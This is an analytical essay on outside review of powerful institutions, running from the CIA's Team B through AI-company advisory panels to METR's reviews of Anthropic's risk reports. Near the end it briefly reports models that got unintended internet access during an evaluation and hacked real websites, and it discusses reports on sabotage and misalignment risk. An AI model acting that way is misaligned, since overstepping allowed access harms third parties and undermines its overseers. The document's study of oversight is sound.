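On December 2, 1976, Pipes told the team that the CIA had refused to declassify the report. He planned to ask the advisory board to give it as wide an audience as possible, and suggested that members could publish articles that contained no secret information. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and help its critics.

The story reached the press within weeks. On December 26 the *New York Times* reported a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee called this claim incorrect. Readers could not check it, because both the estimate and the report were secret. The committee could not determine who was responsible for the leaks.

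The official estimate, dated December 21, became somewhat gloomier. It stated that Soviet leaders hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom in foreign policy. Military intelligence agencies dissented because they considered this too mild, while the State Department considered it too strong and also dissented. Garthoff concludes that Team B made some of the CIA's language more cautious and encouraged the military dissenters, but had little direct effect on the estimates. He attributes later changes that seemed to adopt Team B's technical criticisms to new evidence. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) instead credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. Garthoff's account has the advantage of comparing the estimates year by year, though he wrote it for a volume that the CIA published.

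### The policy debate up to 1981

Team B had more opportunity to influence politics. Some advisory board members were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against arms control agreements and easing tensions with Moscow. President Carter abolished the board in 1977, but in February 1978 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that Team B's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

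The debate increasingly focused on a "window of vulnerability", a period when accurate Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. By 1978 the official estimate put the start of this period in 1980 or 1981, close to the dates Team B had given. Garthoff attributes the change to Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which went better than analysts had expected. The CIA later found that it had overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and by the mid-1980s it had moved the projected window to the early 1990s.

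Ronald Reagan campaigned for president in 1980 on the need to meet a growing Soviet threat. After he took office in January 1981, Pipes joined the National Security Council staff, and William Casey, a former member of both the advisory board and the Committee on the Present Danger, became CIA director. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses whether the outside experts contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s.

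The leaks may have had an effect, since they gave critics of arms control the apparent support of people who had seen the secret evidence. But the Soviet Union was adding weapons, and it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Reagan might well have won on the same platform and appointed the same people even if Team B had never met.

### What Team B got right

The best evidence in Team B's favour comes from the intelligence staff it criticised. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal CIA review, faulted the team's alternative view as "asserted, not documented". But after checking estimates back to 1960, the reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging and called the record disturbing. Under Khrushchev, Soviet leaders had considered relying on deterrence alone, but they dropped the idea in the mid-1960s. Analysts could have learned this from Soviet writings they already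 had, and might then have expected a much larger missile force.

Team B was also right that the CIA had long underestimated what the Soviet military cost. Someone who had seen the Soviet budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate for that year.

In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) blamed American scientists for persuading the government that nuclear weapons could only deter. He argued that they had ignored Soviet military journals, which discussed how to win a nuclear war. The journals support his criticism of the analysts better than his conclusion about Soviet leaders. Military officers are supposed to plan for victory, and their articles do not show that the politicians above them thought it achievable. Garthoff says no evidence has emerged that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win such a war.

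Team B had good reason to reject the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but the assumption it adopted instead was just as hard to test. It interpreted Soviet caution as a sign that Moscow was still too weak to be aggressive, and Soviet offers to limit weapons as attempts to weaken the United States.

### Choosing both sides

The senators disagreed about whether a one-sided panel could be useful. Their committee concluded that, because of who was on the team reviewing Soviet objectives, "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". Senator Gary Hart went further and called the review "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker.

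Moynihan replied that a review meant to find out why earlier estimates had been too low should employ people who disagreed with those estimates. He compared it to asking sceptics in 1962 to examine the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that the committee could not judge the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to say which side was right.

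Moynihan's argument justifies inviting hawkish critics, but not leaving out everyone who thought the estimates might be too high. The official analysts did not argue that side, because they had to defend a compromise among the military services, the CIA and the State Department. Wallop's objection was reasonable in 1978, but later evidence on weapons has mostly contradicted Team B.

The exercise still had some benefits. The Senate committee thought the teams on missile accuracy and air defence had clearly made a constructive contribution, perhaps because their questions were narrower and both sides could argue from measurements. According to an internal CIA memo, the dispute had created a demand for deeper study of Soviet objectives, and the agency would probably need outside scholars to do it.

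Team B wanted the government to repeat the experiment about every two years with different members, and to attach a review of past forecasts to each major estimate. The Senate committee also favoured outside reviews, but wanted broadly representative panels and closer supervision. Under either plan, a sponsor could still try to choose reviewers likely to give the answer it wanted. One remedy would be to appoint a second, equally senior team with the opposite suspicion, and give both teams the same documents and time. In 1976 such a team could have asked whether the Soviet economy could afford the forces that Team B predicted.

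## Panels appointed by AI companies

Team B's sponsors chose members who shared their suspicions, but a Senate committee later investigated the exercise and published its findings. A company that appoints a panel has the same freedom to choose members, and usually no legislature checks the result. Axon, a police equipment maker, appointed such a panel in 2018, and Google appointed one in 2019. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed a third and agreed with Microsoft to create a fourth. Axon does not develop frontier AI, but its board worked for four years and left by far the fullest record.

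### Google's council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The company had adopted AI principles the year before, after a backlash over Project Maven, its AI work for the Pentagon. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider some of the "most complex challenges" arising under those principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning.

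Google chose all eight members, including a privacy researcher, a philosopher, and the former diplomat William Burns. Dyan Gibbens, who ran a small automation company with business in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, were also members. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. Walker told a conference that he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", according to NDTV. His announcement of the council did not mention access to internal documents, staff or unreleased products.

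The council's work would also have overlapped with that of Google's internal reviewers. According to 9to5Google (2019), these included a team for first assessments and two groups of senior experts and executives for the hardest questions. Google had already decided not to offer face recognition technology, the example Walker used.

Android Authority's *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* reports that objections began almost at once and that most concerned James. More than 2,000 Google employees signed an open letter demanding her removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. Walker added a note to his original post saying that the council could not work as the company had wanted "in the current environment."

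There was a case for including James. Federal law requires government panels to balance points of view, and a company whose products reach people of every political opinion has reason to do the same. The protesters thought that someone with her record should not advise on fairness, even if she added balance. Google could have responded without closing the council, by replacing her or going ahead with the other members. Closing it was easy because Google did not need the council's advice for any pending decision, and the employees, whom Google needed far more than it needed the advisers, were angry.

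### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. It set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on products, not to approve them. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains the arrangements in unusual detail.

Axon picked the board's first members, after consulting some of them about the others. The board itself suggested and ratified later members. By June 2019 it had eleven, including computer scientists, lawyers and former police chiefs. Each received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the meeting fee or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that wrote the agendas and helped prepare the report. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

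The members had better access than many government panels. They sent detailed written questions to Axon's engineers and reported that they had received all the information they asked for. The company promised to consult them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to describe the data behind its algorithms and how people might misuse those algorithms. Employees worried about a product could go to a designated board member. Axon spent so much of the early meetings presenting its products that members had little time to discuss them, so it began sending briefings in advance.

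Members signed limited confidentiality agreements. They could discuss a product only once it was public, so information about products Axon dropped before announcing them stayed secret. This protected Axon's plans, but it could also hide the board's best work, since members who talked the company out of a bad idea might never be able to say what it was.

The board's first public advice concerned software that compares faces seen by a body camera with a database. Members considered using it to identify drivers who had forgotten their licences, find missing people, and spot people on a most-wanted list. They distrusted general claims of accuracy because software that was right 99.9 percent of the time in ideal conditions could do badly on a moving camera in poor light. Engineers can usually reduce false matches only by accepting more missed ones, and the right balance depends on the use. A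 false match matters less in a search for a missing person than in a search for someone on a most-wanted list, where it could lead an officer to expect danger from an innocent person.

The board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and that it performed worse on women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit to not developing the technology and to reply publicly. Axon did both on June 27, 2019. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, saying that the technology "raises serious ethical concerns".

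This advice was easy to follow, since Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. But body cameras were one of its main products, other companies were moving quickly, and a public promise made it more awkward to join them. Members later described a harder concession, in which Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media. The company also rejected some of their advice.

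### The drone announcement of 2022

In the spring of 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would fly one only where it might save an officer from using a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. Members thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

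A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May. On June 2, Axon announced a much larger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras that would stream live video. The board had warned for years against constant live surveillance. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members pleaded with the company to pull back before the announcement, and Axon broke its commitment to consult them.

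Nine of the 13 members of Axon's panel resigned on June 6. Earlier advisers who disagreed with an official had mostly stayed and kept quiet, but these nine explained publicly why they were leaving. They had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, but they objected when it rushed ahead with a plan they had barely seen.

Axon paused the project and said it had only meant to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Smith thought it unfortunate that members had left before he could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so no emergency justified "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Friedman's argument is stronger, because the board had been meeting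 with the company for four years and could have held the conversation first.

Despite the vote against the trial, Axon announced a more ambitious plan within weeks. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, which came within days, although the plan would have been controversial without them. The resignations also ended the members' access. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, an article by Reilly in The Markup, later reported that Axon had bought a military drone maker.

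The face recognition promise has also weakened. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that could recognise faces. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. The board's advice had depended on the state of the technology in 2019, so Axon had not promised to stay out of face recognition permanently. But the board had also wanted evidence of real benefits, and an open, democratic decision in each place that adopted it. Most of the people who set those conditions had left by the time Axon returned to the question.

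### The panel that would verify AGI

Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. Its rights under their contract would change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

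On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an "independent expert panel" would verify any such declaration. Several of Microsoft's commercial rights now depended on AGI, and two of them explicitly on the panel's verdict. Six months later, on April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published revised terms that removed most of this:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
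|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI products that developers build on | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

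A finding that AGI had arrived would have helped OpenAI and cost Microsoft money, so it made sense to have a neutral panel decide. The panel would have been more like a commercial arbitrator than an advisory panel, because its verdict would have changed what the two companies owed each other. It would have had no authority over safety. OpenAI did not need the panel's approval to train or release any model, and the panel could not start work until OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

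The companies never disclosed who would serve on the panel, how they would choose, pay or dismiss its members, what it could examine, or whether it could publish its reasons. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that they gave no criteria, and that the two chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, showed in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition of AGI.

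*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the published versions of the two companies' definition of AGI. The wording in the original 2019 contract was close to the charter's, and became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2024 that a later agreement tied AGI to systems able to earn investors about $100 billion. A panel applying that test would have needed financial expertise more than technical expertise.

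On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that OpenAI's new deals with other investors had not altered their partnership (OpenAI, 2026). They said that the contract's definition of AGI and the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They did not reveal the definition or name any panel members.

Two months later, in their April announcement about the contract, the companies no longer mentioned the panel. They described OpenAI's payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. He is very likely right, although the companies did not say so, and the announcement leaves open whether a panel verdict could still affect Microsoft's rights to research methods.

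Microsoft and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to drop the panel. A fixed end date is easier to plan around than a ruling on a disputed concept, and Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". But when a private contract creates a panel, the parties can end it whenever they both agree, as these companies did. By contrast, changing the reactor safety committee's duties required an act of Congress.

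### OpenAI's well-being council

Two weeks before announcing the AGI panel, OpenAI introduced a council of eight researchers and clinicians. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's task was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI selected the members and had already consulted many of them informally, for example on parental controls. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* reports that the council had met once by then, to be introduced to the teams working on ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

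Hours after OpenAI announced the council, Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, he had not warned his employees, and the timing frustrated some of them.

The Journal found that all eight members later opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to get access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, feared that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". At one point, the company's age checks were mistaking about 12 percent of minors for adults.

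OpenAI kept working on the feature and planned to allow only text at launch. In early March 2026 it postponed the release but still intended to go ahead. Later that month a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was "on hold" indefinitely, according to Business Today (2026). Android Authority reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

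The company therefore ended up doing what the council had wanted, for much the same reasons, but it is harder to show that the council influenced the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says that investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive. Both rely on the same Financial Times report, which cited anonymous sources. OpenAI was also cutting other projects and had shut down Sora that week.

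The sequence of events suggests that eight unanimous experts could not stop the feature alone. They may have given employees and investors better arguments, but dependence and access by children were fairly obvious dangers that staff could have raised without a council. OpenAI had not published the warning when it put the feature on hold, and outsiders knew about the warning because someone had talked to a newspaper.

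### Why companies want private panels

The main attraction of a company-appointed panel is that the company can consult it early and quickly. A federal committee, by contrast, needs a charter, public notice of its meetings and a government officer present. Axon's board could discuss a product before the company had designed it, when it was still easy to change. Its members found early involvement essential and recommended it to other AI boards. In one case, they had learned about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it.

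Private discussion can also be more candid. Engineers are less likely to volunteer a product's weaknesses if their answers might be published, and companies don't want competitors to read their plans. The Axon board argued in 2019 that its confidentiality agreements had encouraged open conversation while leaving members free to criticise the company in public. Its members were then on good terms with Axon, but the nine who resigned in 2022, and had no reason to flatter the company, still credited the board with real influence. They described its "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of building, and had used what they learned to inform the public and press for legislation.

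Acting quickly can also help a company avoid its own panel. Axon announced the school drones within weeks of the board's vote on a much smaller plan, and Altman announced erotic chats before the well-being council had properly begun. A rule requiring companies to wait for their panel's advice on a product would have slowed both decisions. Axon had made such a promise, but nobody outside the company could enforce it.

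### The charge of legitimation

Critics worry that a panel makes a company look careful without giving anyone power over it. In April 2018, before Axon's board had published anything, more than 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to its members. The groups called live face recognition on body cameras "categorically unethical" and argued that the review would have "no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities. Axon had invited several civil rights advocates to join, and most declined, some because of the confidentiality agreements.

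By refusing, the groups kept their names off decisions they might oppose, but they also left the board without knowledge that its members admitted it badly wanted. The board still came close to the groups' position on face recognition, but its objection was to the technology's current performance, and it would not rule the technology out permanently. This difference mattered when Axon began its trial in Edmonton.

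The four panels provide less direct evidence of legitimation than the 1969 missile defence debate, when a Pentagon official named a physicist who opposed the system as someone he had consulted. Google's council embarrassed the company instead of protecting it. Axon's board members told the public not to rely on boards like theirs and asked governments to regulate face recognition. The well-being council's debut could have made people think that experts had approved the erotic chats Altman announced the same day, but if OpenAI had planned to use the council as cover, its staff would probably not have been surprised.

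The AGI panel fits the criticism better. Microsoft and OpenAI could call it independent for six months without naming anyone on it, so journalists had no members to question. Outside experts also cannot check a claim that the company will define later. In an article on the companies' shifting definitions, The Decoder points out that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist planned to build an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means" at that point.

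OpenAI has since tried a more formal arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, sets out how four outside organisations will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, with written rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication.

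## Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added rules for outside review to its safety policy in February 2026, nine months before OpenAI published its rules for embedded assessors. An external reviewer examines a company's argument that its models are safe enough and states whether the argument holds. This job is narrower than that of Axon's board, which advised on products. But the reviewer publishes a judgement on a specific document, so outsiders can see where the reviewer and the company disagree.

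### When the policy requires a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the catastrophic dangers Anthropic considered, what its models can do, what precautions it has taken, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company experts write the report, and the chief executive and another senior official approve it.

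The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Without such a request, review is compulsory only when two conditions are both met:

- Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
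- The public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the speed is a high bar because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain would be 81-fold.

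The policy requires reviewers to understand how tests of AI models can mislead, and to have reasons to be candid. They should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. A reviewing organisation "may not have a financial interest in Anthropic", and the same rule applies to the people doing the review and their superiors. Those people also must not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

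In a full review, the reviewers see the whole report except for anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and reasoning, recommend ways to reduce risk, and say whether the public redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

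On paper, these publication terms are better than JASON's, because the agencies that pay for JASON's studies can withhold them. But the review comes late. After the chief executive approves the report, Anthropic sends it to its board, and it sends it to outside reviewers within a week of that. The company says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board considers the report. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer a reviewer's objections or to delay a model because of them.

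### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people without a financial stake in the company some control over it. In 2023, the company said the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its board. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors, much as JASON's members do.

Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about reviewers. Since April 29, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a risk report even when the policy does not otherwise require one (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. These changes make it harder for the company to choose a sympathetic reviewer, or to avoid review by deciding that no model has crossed the threshold.

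The trust can request either a public or a private review, so a request does not guarantee that outsiders will learn the result. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when Anthropic published it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trust may have seen no need, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, was already reviewing Anthropic's reports voluntarily.

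### METR and the survey of 16 employees

METR had tried out this kind of work in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), before the policy provided for it. In March 2026 it started on a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The section concerned the danger that AI might automate research and development (R&D), speeding up work on weapons or on AI itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reconstructs Anthropic's argument:

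1. Automated research could be dangerous in many fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for all of them, because it understands that field best.
2. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, so it could not fully automate AI research.
3. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. The evidence therefore came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, Anthropic reported, believed that the model met the threshold.
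4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator, but it wanted Anthropic to make the case, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. It also objected that AI could be dangerous without automating research completely. If models did all the engineering and experiments while people chose only the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. This objection is hard for Anthropic to reject, because its own policy counted dramatic acceleration as enough to cross the threshold.

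METR had several complaints about the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 percent, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

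Five of the 16 employees had not chosen that answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure. But it warned that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in conversation than in a survey. The survey also opened with its purpose, which was to help rule the threshold in or out, and included a table on abilities "that we don't expect to see".

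One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted this person as saying no. METR learned this only from its correspondence with the company, so readers of the public report could not have found the miscount, though they could have criticised the small sample. Anthropic had also given METR a private document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of research, and the survey questions. METR drew too on material from its March review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had shared five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

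METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons that Anthropic had not given. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

On April 27 METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood, while the updated version took account of two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, fixing the miscount and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR published both on May 8 and recommended the original, so Anthropic could correct its report without erasing the record of the mistake (METR, 2026). The updated version kept the main criticisms, including those about the 50 percent answer and partial automation.

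METR's review took about two months, twice as long as the policy allows for a compulsory review. It came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, and it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although the policy promises reviewers much more freedom. It did not use the veto or remove anything, and it had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

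### What changed by the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models in use on July 15, including two unreleased ones. It gave more direct evidence about automated research than the February survey had. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one test measured how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and the stronger unreleased model scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

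METR had asked for better measures of progress and more attention to acceleration, so its review may have influenced these changes. But Anthropic had other reasons to make them. In April it had clarified that its threshold concerned the speed of AI progress, and its older tests had stopped registering improvements in its models.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

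A reviewer who sees only a report can test its reasoning but is unlikely to find an incident that the company missed. Mowshowitz points out that during one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to check its past records.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

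Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

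The central estimate is close to the doubling described in Anthropic's policy, though Anthropic might use a different baseline from METR's. If the true figure is 1.3, the company is well short of the threshold. The estimate does not make outside review compulsory, because the policy lets Anthropic decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

So far, METR's reviews have visibly affected the wording of Anthropic's reports and perhaps the evidence in them, but not the release of any model. This may be partly because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. A review that found a high risk would be a better test of whether Anthropic would change its plans.

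### How much evaluators can see and publish

METR's terms varied between projects. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay and summarised the evaluation in September (METR, 2026), but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

| Work published in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May: automated research in the February report | The report, private documents and written answers | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
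| September: Mythos 5.1 before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit |
| October: misalignment in the August report | The internal report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| November: pace of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

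The access behind the November assessment was part of a wider change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis. METR had said in the spring that it wanted Anthropic to give up the veto and keep only the right to redact. That request was probably not the only cause, because Anthropic had also promised stronger outside assessment in September and signed a White House accord on using independent evaluators.

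OpenAI also gave outside researchers three weeks of deep access in 2026 and later widened its monitoring.

Anthropic and METR agree on much of what evaluators need. In its announcement, Anthropic lists expertise and independence, and says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. METR also wants to be able to tell readers when a company has redacted something and whether the findings depend on the missing material.

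Companies fear that published details could help people misuse their models or help competitors catch up. Anthropic told METR that it made its November redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is partly commercial, but it is also about safety if faster progress elsewhere would make AI more dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

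Better access makes secrecy harder to avoid. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's reviews when METR had seen relatively little, but a great deal once METR had seen sensitive data. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned more from this than from the summary of JASON's plutonium study, which the nuclear weapons agency first released entirely blacked out. But METR said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts cannot offer their own without seeing it.

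### A policy the company can rewrite

Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, and three of the revisions affected outside review:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | Clarified that the threshold means doubling the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.2, April 29 | Let the trust request reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrowed the threshold, required Anthropic to disclose each redaction, and let different reviewers examine different sections |

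The July change to the threshold shows how much the requirement for outside review depends on definitions. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, since a threefold gain each year takes two years to reach ninefold, but the overall pace has not changed. Version 3.4 does not count this as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. But the change makes compulsory review less likely, and Anthropic made it only months before METR concluded that the company's models might already have crossed the threshold.

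Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or otherwise get around their thresholds whenever a model crosses one without seeming dangerous, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but has not technically crossed one. If he is right, a company's judgement at the time matters more than its written rules, so the rules give outsiders little basis for predicting when a review will happen.

Version 3.0 had already weakened the policy in a more important way. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company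 to. Mowshowitz also wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and he welcomed the risk reports and the move towards outside review. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. But it noted that the reports still relied largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

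That account has been fairly candid. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but changed his mind after Anthropic voluntarily disclosed alarming information in the August one. The policy also provides for an outside check, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check does not cover whether the company's decisions were sound, and the board needs only to consult the trust before changing the procedures.

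Anthropic's recommendations go further than its policy. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments require this, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review companies that volunteer. The reactor safety committee's reviews became compulsory and public only when Congress required this by law, and even then its advice was not binding.

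### The shortage of independent reviewers

METR wrote all of the outside reviews described here. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are no well-established organisations for this work. Besides METR, it uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps other businesses adopt Claude. In October it was in early talks with several more organisations.

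The conflict-of-interest rule excludes shareholders and close relatives but does not mention past jobs at AI companies, professional friendships or the hope of being hired later. In such a small field, excluding everyone with these ties might leave no qualified reviewers.

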